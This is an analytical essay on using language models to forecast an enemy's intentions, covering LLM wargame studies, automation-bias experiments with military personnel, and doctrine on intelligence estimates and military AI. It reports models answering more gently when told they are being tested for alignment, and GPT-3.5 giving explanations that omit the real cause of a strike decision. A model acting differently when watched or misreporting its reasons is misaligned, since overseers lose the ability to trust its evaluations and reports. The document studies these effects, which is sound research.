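To choose well in this game, a seeker only needs to identify which option the opponent is more likely to pick. If the true chance of the left option is 55%, a seeker that estimates it at 95% will make the same choice as one that estimates it correctly, and will win just as often. Results alone therefore don't show whether a seeker is overconfident. Similarly, the outcome alone doesn't show that a commander who correctly expected an attack was far too sure of it.

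In 24 recorded matches, GPT-5.4 had to report what its opponent believed about its next choice. The opponents' beliefs were typically about 11 percentage points away from 50%. GPT-5.4's reports were typically off by about 16 points, so it would have done better by answering 50% every time. In a smaller test, giving GPT-5.4 the correct belief raised the share of rounds in which it made the best choice from 67% to 96%. It was much better at using information about its opponent's thinking than at inferring that thinking from past moves.

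If the same holds in a real crisis, one intercepted message about what the enemy expects could improve a model's forecast more than another month of observed troop movements. But a war is very different from a game with two options, and an enemy can plant a false message.

*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) compares confidence with accuracy, which Payne's study did not do. Joshi invented a form of chess in which each player can secretly transfer the king's role to another piece, and capturing the piece that holds the role wins the game. Every turn, the language model chose a move and gave probabilities for where its opponent's secret king was. Across two sets of games, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured a piece 62 times after giving it more than a 50% chance of being the secret king, and was right once. A well-calibrated player would have been right at least 31 times.

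The rules exaggerate the problem somewhat. A correct capture ends the game, so a single game can contain several confident mistakes but only one confident success. A sensible opponent also tends to leave worthless pieces exposed and protect the valuable one. But a good player would allow for that, and these effects seem too small to explain 61 errors out of 62. The choice of model matters more. Joshi notes that another benchmark had ranked Flash-Lite the worst calibrated of 15 models, and his samples for stronger models are small, with 8 to 24 confident captures each.

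Selection probably adds to the overconfidence here. A player captures a piece when it looks most likely to be the secret king, so the captured pieces tend to be ones whose chances the model overestimated. A commander who strikes only when the stated chance of attack is very high would also tend to act on overestimates. The same can happen when software reports only the places where an attack looks most likely.

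### Why models escalate

In Payne's tournament, at least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. Full nuclear war occurred three times, twice by accident and once because Gemini chose it.

Claude predicted its opponents most accurately and also used nuclear weapons in the largest share of its games, 86%. The rules help explain this. Each turn, the player that chose the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap, so a player that correctly expected a nuclear demonstration could gain territory by choosing a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents most often but used nuclear weapons in the smallest share of its games, so a model's restraint is not evidence that it understands its opponent.

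Earlier studies had found that models escalate. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play eight fictional countries over 14 simulated days, and all five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. Max Lamparth and colleagues, also in 2024, compared models with 107 human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were more aggressive and barely distinguished between opponents with different characteristics. Neither study scored forecasts of the other side's next move, and both used models that are now several generations old.

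One explanation for the escalation is the models' training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, note that the classic texts on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to end a war or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. They keep their doubts private, so a model trained on public texts would learn the exaggeration.

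This seems plausible as an explanation of how the models act, but it explains less about how they forecast. Gemini expected too much aggression from its opponents, GPT-5.2 expected too little, and Claude did neither. If the models had simply absorbed an exaggerated picture of nuclear resolve, all three should have expected too much. The three companies probably trained their models on many of the same texts, so the difference is more likely to come from later training or from the opponents each model faced.

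The design of the game may also explain the escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe three versions of a wargame they ran at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the AI players set their own goals and avoided war, although they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, but the players still found ways out of the crisis. In the third, the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the conflict turned nuclear.

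League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write their own moves, whereas Payne's had to pick from a list, and League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model, varying the goals and the type of move separately. Their results still show that escalation isn't inevitable when language models play a nuclear crisis.

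Simple changes to a model's instructions or settings can also reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the Rivera experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B, and ran each variation ten times. Asking the model to think about ways to de-escalate before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57%. Lowering its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, from 1 to almost 0 cut the score by 48%. Including a summary of research on conflict escalation in the prompt cut it by only 8%.

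Elbaum and Panter argue on this basis that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They measured what a model recommends, but not whether it understood the other countries any better. A staff that uses the same instructions for every task could even make its forecasts worse. An instruction to look for peaceful solutions may be sensible when the staff is planning its own moves, but it could lead the model to expect an enemy to look for them too.

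Models' answers also change when the prompt says they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. In half the trials, Chupilkin added one sentence saying the model was "tested for alignment with human values". Average willingness fell from about 21 to 7, and it fell for every model.

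The sentence also changed what influenced the models most. Without it, the chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models, but with it, civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12. A model that detects it is being tested may therefore make an enemy leader who cares mainly about winning seem gentler than he is. In an obvious game, a model might instead escalate more freely because it recognises that nobody can get hurt. Chupilkin did not ask the models to predict anyone else's decisions, so it remains unknown whether signs of testing also change their forecasts.

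### Treating a simulated enemy as a forecast

A staff might have a language model play the enemy in 1,000 games, see it attack in 900, and tell the commander that there is a 90% chance of attack. That figure measures how often the model attacks in that role, and the real enemy may decide differently. The large number of games would still make the figure look solid. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise but wrong answer.

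In an extreme case from a set of Napoleonic wargames, the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Anyone who treated the results as a forecast would have been 100% sure of an invasion, when the model was only repeating history. A current crisis has no recorded ending, but a model might still repeat the ending of a famous crisis that looks similar.

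In the border games, Red's behaviour changed when the designers gave it a goal, but an enemy's goal is usually part of what a commander is trying to find out. If the designers tell the simulated enemy that it wants to conquer the province, it will probably try to, and the estimated likelihood of an attack will reflect their assumption. A staff can reduce this problem by running the game with several goals and reporting the results separately. They might report, for example, that the enemy usually attacks if it wants the province but rarely if it wants a trade agreement. The commander would still need evidence about which of these the enemy wants.

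A single run can also mislead because a model's answer may change when the question is repeated. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, what a country should do in a range of nuclear crises. They put each question to each model five times, changing only the order of the possible answers. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the questions about escalation. A staff officer who asked once would see no sign of this inconsistency.

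This disagreement is useful because it shows the officer that the model has no settled answer. Lowering the temperature, as Elbaum and Panter suggest for reducing escalation, would hide much of it. The model would give nearly the same answer each time, and an officer who asked five times to be safe might mistake the repetition for confirmation. For forecasting, it is better to leave some randomness in and report how much the answers vary. Even then, four matching answers out of five don't mean the prediction has an 80% chance of being right.

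A country's name can also affect a model's answer. Jensen and colleagues put different countries into otherwise identical scenarios, and seven of the eight models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use most often when advising North Korea. This could reflect real differences in strategy or a reputation the models picked up from their training texts, and the researchers say they cannot tell which from their design. An officer could repeat a forecast with the country's name removed. If the estimated chance of attack fell from 80% to 50%, the officer would know how much of the forecast depended on the name and could ask what evidence justified the difference.

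Panda and Reddie see a more modest role for language models, which is to help human players think through how an adversary might respond. This is easier than forecasting, because a list of possible enemy moves is useful if it includes some that the staff had overlooked, and the staff can judge each move themselves. In the game that Claude lost on turn 11, such a list would probably have included a threat against Claude's cities, since Claude had written that desperation might change its opponent's behaviour.

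## How military personnel respond to AI advice

The crew of the USS Vincennes disregarded correct information from their computer, and Patriot crews in Iraq accepted their system's wrong classifications. These accidents show that crews can make both mistakes, but not how common each one is, because nobody investigates the times when a crew used its computer sensibly. Researchers can find out by giving people advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and recording who follows it. Most of these experiments measure people's decisions, and only a few also measure their confidence.

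### The aircraft-identification task

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) reports the largest experiment, a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten harder rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer.

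In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether to describe the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether to make the recommendation right or wrong.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they could. How often they did so after AI advice varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. The predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. In their view, beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and experienced people are better balanced.

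The curve shows how much people relied on advice, but not whether they were right to do so. A change of answer counts whether good advice corrected a mistake or bad advice misled the person. A more informative result is that, among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

Most participants had good reason to want help. They got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, and guessing would have given 2.5. The advice was also right only half the time, but they had no way of knowing this. Someone told that an algorithm has had "extensive testing and training" would sensibly expect it to do better than guessing. Some of the apparent automation bias was therefore reasonable trust in a misleading description.

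### West Point cadets and civilians

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The main comparison covers only rounds in which participants received AI advice and could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

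| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch when the advice was right | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Adjusted rate of following wrong advice, in wrong-advice rounds only | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The rates in the last row are about twice as high because they leave out rounds in which the advice was right. The totals of 1,592 and 516 seem to include every easier round with AI advice. Each participant had five easier rounds, and four of the nine treatments involved AI, so 236 cadets should have produced about 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524 such rounds. The advice was right in about half of them, so nobody could have followed wrong advice there. Dividing the cadets' 20 errors by the other half of the 516 rounds, or 258, gives about 8%, and the same calculation for civilians gives about 18%. The adjusted rates also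 allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and background in and attitudes to AI. They are a better guide to how likely an officer is to follow AI advice when it is wrong.

The 45% figure for rejecting correct advice is harder to interpret because it appears to include people whose first answer already matched the advice, so they had nothing to change. The cadets had got 77% of their practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians. If the cadets' first answers were right equally often in the 258 rounds where they received correct advice, they already agreed with the advice in about 199 of them. That leaves 59 rounds in which they could have rejected it, and they did so in 30, or about half. For civilians, the same calculation gives about 80%.

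These are rough estimates, since the main rounds were harder than the practice rounds. They suggest that, despite the equal figures in the table, cadets could have been both more willing than civilians to accept correct advice and less willing to accept wrong advice. The published data are also inconsistent. The tables show that cadets changed 14% of their answers and civilians 23%, but the text gives rates about half as high.

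Kahn and colleagues also found that cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was not. It made little difference to them whether the adviser was human or AI. The civilians barely responded to either description. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. But the advice was wrong equally often under both descriptions, so the cadets were responding to claimed rather than actual accuracy. Trusting such claims is sensible if the army describes its software honestly, but it would leave officers vulnerable to a supplier's exaggerations.

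Something other than military training could explain why the cadets did better. They took the survey three years after the civilians, and ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, so the cadets had far more chance to see AI make mistakes. They were all at an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did earned a little course credit. Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of AI and that the average person's knowledge of AI had changed little. The second point is doubtful for young people with a university education, who are among the heaviest users of chatbots. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove training was the cause.

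Neither survey measured how sure participants were. A cadet who correctly rejected the advice while 55% sure counts the same as one who was 99% sure, so the surveys can't show whether AI advice made anyone overconfident.

### Approving strikes

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested decisions closer to those of a real headquarters. The researchers built a replica of an AI system used for military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property).

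*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias. Shereshevsky notes that many legal scholars had assumed people would approve whatever AI recommended, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

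Approving more of the human analysts' targets would be reasonable if they made fewer errors than the AI.

The wider gap at high collateral damage also doesn't have to mean that people trusted AI less in those cases. For example, an officer might be 92% sure of a target when a human analyst identifies it and 85% sure when AI does. If the officer requires 80% certainty for a strike that endangers few civilians, either identification is enough. If the officer requires 90% when many civilians could die, only the human analyst's identification is enough. The difference in trust is seven points in both cases, but it changes the decision only when many civilians could die. Researchers who want to measure trust therefore need to ask participants for a probability as well as a decision.

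Greater acceptance of AI advice does not necessarily mean better calibration either. Imagine that an AI system recommends 100 targets, of which 80 are correct. Without explanations, officers approve 50 of them, including 40 correct ones. With explanations, they approve 70. If all 20 extra targets are correct, the explanations have helped officers tell good recommendations from bad ones, and 86% of the approved targets are now correct. If only 16 of the extra 20 are correct, the share stays at 80%, and the officers have merely become easier to persuade. According to the abstract, explanations led to "more thoughtful evaluations", which would fit the first case. To confirm this, researchers would have to compare how much explanations raised approval of correct and incorrect recommendations.

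### When people can see for themselves

In an Australian experiment, AI labels had no detectable effect on the choices of trainee officers. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe the experiment in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* They tested 81 trainees at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and played a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. A stranger appeared carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone. The trainees could click a mouse to shoot, but their orders required a "positive identification of hostile intent".

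Some clips had no labels. Others had boxes around people and objects with labels like those image-recognition software produces, and the researchers made some of the labels wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels significantly changed how often the trainees made the correct decision.

Correct labels could have prevented many mistakes. The published estimates imply that, in one set of clips, trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29% when the stranger had a camera, so they seem to have shot most of the people with cameras. However, the analysis tested for an average effect across weapons and harmless objects, so it could have missed a benefit that occurred only with cameras. With 81 participants, it could also have missed a moderate effect overall.

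The trainees may have ignored the labels because the researchers had warned them that the labels might be wrong. Dobos and colleagues also suggest that people trust their own eyes over an unfamiliar technology. If that is the main reason, the result is weak evidence of how commanders would respond to forecasts of an enemy's plans, because they can't see those plans. The labels also only named objects, and the trainees had to judge for themselves whether the stranger was hostile.

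### A nuclear false alarm

An experiment on nuclear warning comes closer to measuring estimates of intentions, because it asked people how likely an enemy attack was. In *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, Tao describes giving 113 people five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators, such as a sudden drop in communications. Participants had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the percentage chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first.

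One group saw only the indicators. The other two groups also saw a risk assessment, supposedly from an AI system that had used the same 25 indicators. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. For one of the two AI groups, the system was reliable in all four crises, but for the other it gave an absurdly high risk estimate in one low-risk crisis. In the fifth crisis, the indicators suggested little danger, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a strike.

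| Group | Chose to strike in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable | 31.4% |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% |

Participants with the reliable AI also gave significantly higher estimates of the chance of a North Korean launch than those without AI, but those who had seen the AI fail did not. Participants usually chose to strike once they put the chance of a launch above about 61%, so an AI estimate of 67% could lead someone to strike who otherwise would not have.

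The experiment was small. Its percentages are consistent with groups of 34, 35 and 44 people, of whom 3, 11 and 4 respectively chose to strike, so the main result depends on about eight people. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and only 9% had a military affiliation. No group received the same warning from a human expert, so participants might have followed any adviser with a good record, human or AI.

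The experiment shows that AI can raise people's estimates of an enemy's intentions, but it can't show whether people who had seen the AI fail were well calibrated. The AI they saw had been right three times out of four, which may justify taking a new warning somewhat seriously. Because the only test was a false alarm, people who had learned to ignore the AI completely looked as sensible as people who had learned when to doubt it. Testing them with a surprising warning that turned out to be true would have distinguished the two groups.

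Differences in what participants had learned about the AI may explain why these results seem to conflict with the aversion that Israeli personnel showed. Tao's participants saw it succeed four times in a few minutes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A short run of successes can therefore make people too trusting, even if they would be sceptical of an AI they had never used.

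### Answers, explanations and confidence

Experiments with civilians have measured confidence more carefully, and several found that AI raised confidence more than accuracy. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), 1,364 people answered questions before and after seeing a language model's answers. Among those who also saw how confident the model was, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 69.9% and average confidence rose from 68.5% to 84.5%, so their overconfidence grew from about 6 percentage points to about 15. Those who saw only the model's answers also became more confident, but the shift was less clear.

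Explaining an AI's prediction can further widen the gap between confidence and accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw an AI's prediction, then an explanation of it. The prediction raised both their confidence and their accuracy, which went from 37.0% to 49.8%. The explanation raised their confidence again but not their accuracy.

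The researchers had told these participants that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. If that record held for the test questions, the participants would have done much better by copying every prediction. They relied too little on the AI, yet became more confident as they saw its explanations. A commander could make both mistakes by rejecting a good forecast while taking its supporting detail as a sign that the headquarters understands the enemy well.

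Length alone can make an explanation more persuasive. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations increased 301 people's confidence in an AI's answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. If officers react the same way, a staff that asks a language model to expand a one-paragraph attack warning to two pages could raise the commander's confidence in it without adding any evidence.

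Another experiment asked people to predict a language model's behavior. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without and then with its explanation of an earlier answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The sample was small, and a language model isn't an enemy commander. Still, explanations that barely improved the participants' predictions made them much more confident, even though nobody was trying to deceive them.

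An explanation can also leave out the real reason for a recommendation. Tao also gave the nuclear crises to language models. GPT-3.5, now a very old model, chose to strike in nine of ten runs after the reliable AI's false alarm, and in none of ten without AI advice. In five of those nine runs, its explanation did not mention the AI's warning and instead described the indicators as high-risk. An officer reading such an explanation could not have told that another machine's error had led to the decision.

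Some experiments found that explanations affect calibration, but *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence of a substantial difference among the four explanation conditions it compared on two datasets. The data mattered more, since people's confidence followed their accuracy more closely on one dataset than on the other. However, the researchers tested whether people were more accurate when they were more confident, and raising everyone's confidence by 15 points would not change that pattern. Explanations could therefore still have made people more overconfident overall.

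The kind of explanation probably matters too. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites research in which explanations helped people decide when to hand a task to AI, as long as the explanations showed how the model's reasoning differed from a person's. An officer can also check an explanation that lists three intercepts and their sources, but may find nothing to check in two pages of fluent argument.

### What applies to estimates of intentions

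The cadets' low rate of following wrong advice may not carry over to estimates of intentions, because Kahn and colleagues counted only rounds in which the cadets could check the answer for themselves. In the nine-country experiment, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers after AI advice in the harder rounds, where they had less time or could see less of the aircraft. A commander judging whether an enemy has decided to attack always faces conditions similar to those in the harder rounds.

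*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) used questions that participants knew enough to think about but could not solve alone, because people who can check an answer don't need an explanation. The AI was sometimes wrong by design, since people who trust a nearly perfect system will look sensible whether or not they evaluate its answers. Military researchers could use the same approach with intelligence reports.

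Commanders also differ from the participants in ways that could make them trust AI less. They may have days to decide, experienced officers to argue with, and lives at stake. The Israeli personnel were most sceptical of AI when the stakes were highest. But commanders seldom get the feedback that would teach them when to doubt a forecast, whereas a cadet can learn within seconds whether an aircraft was friendly.

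The tendency of AI answers to raise confidence faster than accuracy seems more likely to carry over to military personnel, because it doesn't depend on being able to see the answer. The increase may not be 16 points for a general, though, since participants in those experiments answered ordinary questions with nothing at stake.

Tao's experiment could become a direct test with a few changes. Officers would estimate the chance of an attack before and after seeing an AI forecast, in dozens of crises instead of one. The crises could come from exercises in which human players act as the enemy and write down their decisions in advance, so that there is a right answer even if the players later change course. Some forecasts would be false alarms, and others would be surprising but correct. Researchers could then compare each officer's Brier score and average confidence with and without the forecast,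 and repeat the test using a human adviser with the same track record as the AI.

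## What doctrine and rules require of human judgment

Armed forces have long had rules on how a staff should estimate what an enemy will do, and they now have rules on AI too. The rules on estimates were written for human analysts, and most of the rules on AI were written for weapons, so neither set is very well suited to software that forecasts an enemy's decisions.

Doctrine, the guidance that armed forces publish on how to operate, also binds commanders only loosely. In 2013 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told US commanders to follow joint doctrine unless exceptional circumstances dictated otherwise. According to the Joint Chiefs' web page *Joint Publications Intelligence Series*, doctrine has been only "official advice" since January 2019, and the commander's judgment is "paramount in all situations". Doctrine can therefore shape how staff officers write an estimate, but it can't require a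 general to accept the estimate.

### Estimating what an enemy will do

The current edition of *JP 2-0*, the US manual on joint intelligence, dates from May 2022, and the Congressional Research Service cited it as the definitive guidance in January 2026. The Joint Staff keeps its full list of manuals on a website that requires a government access card, so outsiders know the details mostly from the previous edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Intelligence* (2013).

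In that edition, the Joint Chiefs wanted intelligence officers to predict an enemy's intentions whenever the evidence justified it, and warned that overly cautious officers might avoid doing so. If the evidence was insufficient, officers had to tell the commander that. Officers were also supposed to say how confident they were in each prediction and make sure the commander had considered every course of action open to the enemy. A commander who planned only for the most probable course was accepting a risk.

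Officers were instructed to judge a source's reliability by comparing its past reports with what turned out to be true. A staff that treated an AI forecasting program as a source would therefore have to keep a record of the program's forecasts. But the staff could just as easily treat the program as a tool, and then the instruction wouldn't apply.

Under the 2022 edition, staffs should counter deception by confirming earlier analysis with several analytical methods, according to the Congressional Research Service. Running the same reports through the same program again would hardly meet this guidance, while having an analyst recheck the original intercepts would come much closer.

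The US Army's *Intelligence Preparation of the Battlefield* (ATP 2-01.3, 2019) gives staffs more detailed instructions. The latest version, *ATP 2-01.3 Intelligence Preparation of the Operational Environment* (2024), has a new title and updated terms. Wade's commercial guide to Army doctrine, *Change 1 (FM 3-0, 2025) SMARTupdate to AODS7* (2026), still used the 2024 version in February 2026. The process still has four steps, which are listed in *From Intelligence to Effects*, a DVIDS article on targeting. The staff defines the area, works out how the terrain and weather affect operations, studies how the enemy fights, and determines the enemy's possible courses of action.

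Under the 2019 text, the last step is for staff officers to identify the enemy's likely objectives and list the plans that could achieve them. They rank these plans from most to least likely and mark the one most dangerous to their own force. If time is short, they must develop at least the most likely plan and the most dangerous one. The commander then approves a plan designed mainly to counter the enemy's most likely plan, with contingencies for the others. The Army admits that it is "impossible to predict" which plan the enemy will choose.

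The manual's example comes from *The Defence of Duffer's Drift*, Ernest Swinton's tale of the Boer War. A Boer intelligence officer lists the ways a British platoon leader with 50 soldiers might defend a river crossing, in order of probability. He puts occupying the riverbed last because it would break every rule of British doctrine, but he includes it because it would be so dangerous to the Boers. He then recommends scouting the riverbed and a nearby village. He gives no percentages, so his commander can't tell whether the first option has a 90% or a 30% chance.

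### What "most likely" can hide

Suppose a staff watching troops at a border gives five enemy courses of action these probabilities:

| Enemy course of action | Probability |
|---|---|
| Finish an exercise and stay in place | 30% |
| Attack in the north | 25% |
| Attack in the centre | 20% |
| Attack in the south | 15% |
| Withdraw | 10% |

The briefing slide would list an exercise as the enemy's most likely course of action, even though the chance of an exercise is only 30% and the chance of an attack somewhere is 60%. Under the Army's method, the staff could also have correctly treated the three attacks as one course of action, and the slide would then have listed an attack as most likely.

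Software could make this problem worse by splitting the enemy's options more finely. With ten options, the most likely one might have a probability of just over 10%. A commander who sees that option at the top of a list, accompanied by a map and a timetable, could easily believe it is far more likely.

The "most dangerous" label doesn't give a probability either, because staffs assign it mainly by how much a course of action would threaten their own plan. In the earlier example of a needless alert, the commander should alert the troops whenever the chance of attack is above 10%, but can't tell from the words "most dangerous: attack in the centre" whether the chance is that high.

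The Army's method still has practical advantages. A staff with an hour to plan may have no good basis for choosing between 25% and 30%, and having to develop the enemy's most dangerous course of action stops it from preparing for only one possibility. But a staff that can rank five options usually has some idea of how much they differ in likelihood. A commander would learn much more from "most likely, about one in three" than from the rank alone.

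### Likelihood and confidence

US intelligence agencies have stricter rules for stating uncertainty. They must follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as Directive 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The director reapproved the standards in June 2023, according to the government web page *IC Analytic Standards*. According to the National Intelligence University, the rules on confidence are partly a response to the mistaken 2002 estimate on Iraq, which used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required reviews of whether intelligence reports expressed uncertainty properly, and the first version of the directive followed in 2007.

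Under Directive 203, likelihood is the chance that something will happen, while confidence depends on how good the evidence and reasoning are. An analyst could have high confidence in a 50% forecast if a trusted informant reported that the enemy's war council was evenly split and had yet to vote. Another analyst might think an attack very likely but have low confidence because the judgment rested on one new informant. To avoid confusion, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

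The Joint Chiefs' 2013 manual mixed confidence in a judgment with the likelihood of an event. A chart in it matched low confidence with words such as "possible" and "might", moderate confidence with "likely", and high confidence with "will" and "almost certainly". An officer with excellent evidence that an adversary's council was evenly split would have found no suitable phrase under high confidence.

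Software can cause the same confusion by showing a single figure labelled "confidence". A program might show 90% from three good intercepts and 90% again from three rumours. The figure might be its estimate of the chance of attack, but the commander couldn't tell from it how good the evidence was.

Directive 203 also assigns percentages to words that express likelihood, as do the UK and NATO. The British version, the probability yardstick, comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, a post in the Cabinet Office. The UK adopts NATO doctrine wherever possible, according to its main manual on military intelligence, *Intelligence, Counter-Intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations* (2024). However, the yardstick's ranges differ from those in NATO's 2016 intelligence procedures.

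| Phrase | US Directive 203 | UK yardstick | NATO (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 25–35% | 10–40% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 55–75% | 60–90% |
| Very likely or highly likely | 80–95% | 80–90% | Over 90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 95–100% | No separate term |

A NATO analyst who puts the chance of an attack at 85% would write "likely". An American reader would read that as at most 80%, and a British reader as at most 75%. A language model that combined NATO, American and British reports could use "likely" throughout, and readers would not see the difference. The British yardstick also has gaps between its ranges, so an analyst who estimates 77% has to choose between "likely" and "highly likely".

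Directive 203 never mentions AI, but it applies when an analyst uses an AI forecast in a report. Analysts must describe the sources and methods behind their judgments, distinguish evidence from assumptions and assess plausible alternatives. An analyst who relied on a program's 90% forecast would have to disclose the forecast and discuss the program's weaknesses. If the forecast went straight to a commander's screen, there might be no report for the directive to cover.

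The directive's reach within the armed forces is also limited. Nine of the 18 US intelligence agencies belong to the Defense Department, but a brigade commander's own staff works mainly from Army and joint doctrine. Agencies must regularly review their reports against the standards, but the directive doesn't require them to measure how accurate their forecasts are over many cases. An agency could explain its uncertainty well in every report without learning that only 60% of the events it rates 90% likely actually happen.

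### Rules on military AI

The best-known US rule on military AI, Directive 3000.09, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, and OpenAI cited the revised version when it described its Pentagon contract in February 2026. The directive doesn't cover software that estimates a 90% chance of an attack on Thursday, because that software doesn't select targets or fire weapons. A commander could order a pre-emptive strike based on that forecast without breaking the directive, as long as people chose the targets.

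The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI apply to AI that gives advice as well as to AI in weapons. They require personnel to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, also treats appropriate human judgment as the American approach to military AI in general. This standard is flexible enough to suit almost any system, but it gives an inspector little to check when a commander accepts an AI forecast.

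The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy addresses overconfidence more directly. The United States launched it in 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. They agree to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The State Department counted decision support and intelligence fusion as military AI, so the declaration probably covers forecasts of an enemy's intentions. But it isn't legally binding, it sets no test of whether the training works, and China and Russia have not endorsed it. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a new set of principles. The United States and China did not endorse them.

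NATO's 2021 AI strategy, revised in 2024, also covers more than weapons. Its principles include reliability, traceability and clear human responsibility, and they should apply to the version of Maven that NATO bought in 2025. The UK's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI across defence, in November 2024. A program that forecasts an adversary's intentions should fall under both policies, but neither specifies whether a commander sees the forecast as a percentage, a ranking or a sentence.

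US policy has since put more weight on speed. In a January 2026 strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI, which doesn't fully do what people intend. One of the strategy's seven leading projects, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support. Hegseth also wanted contracts to permit any lawful use of AI. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon began replacing Anthropic's models. Those bans would not have limited forecasts of an enemy's intentions either.

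US nuclear policy covers the information leaders receive as well as the decisions they make. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing or executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A warning from an AI system that an enemy had launched would inform such a decision.

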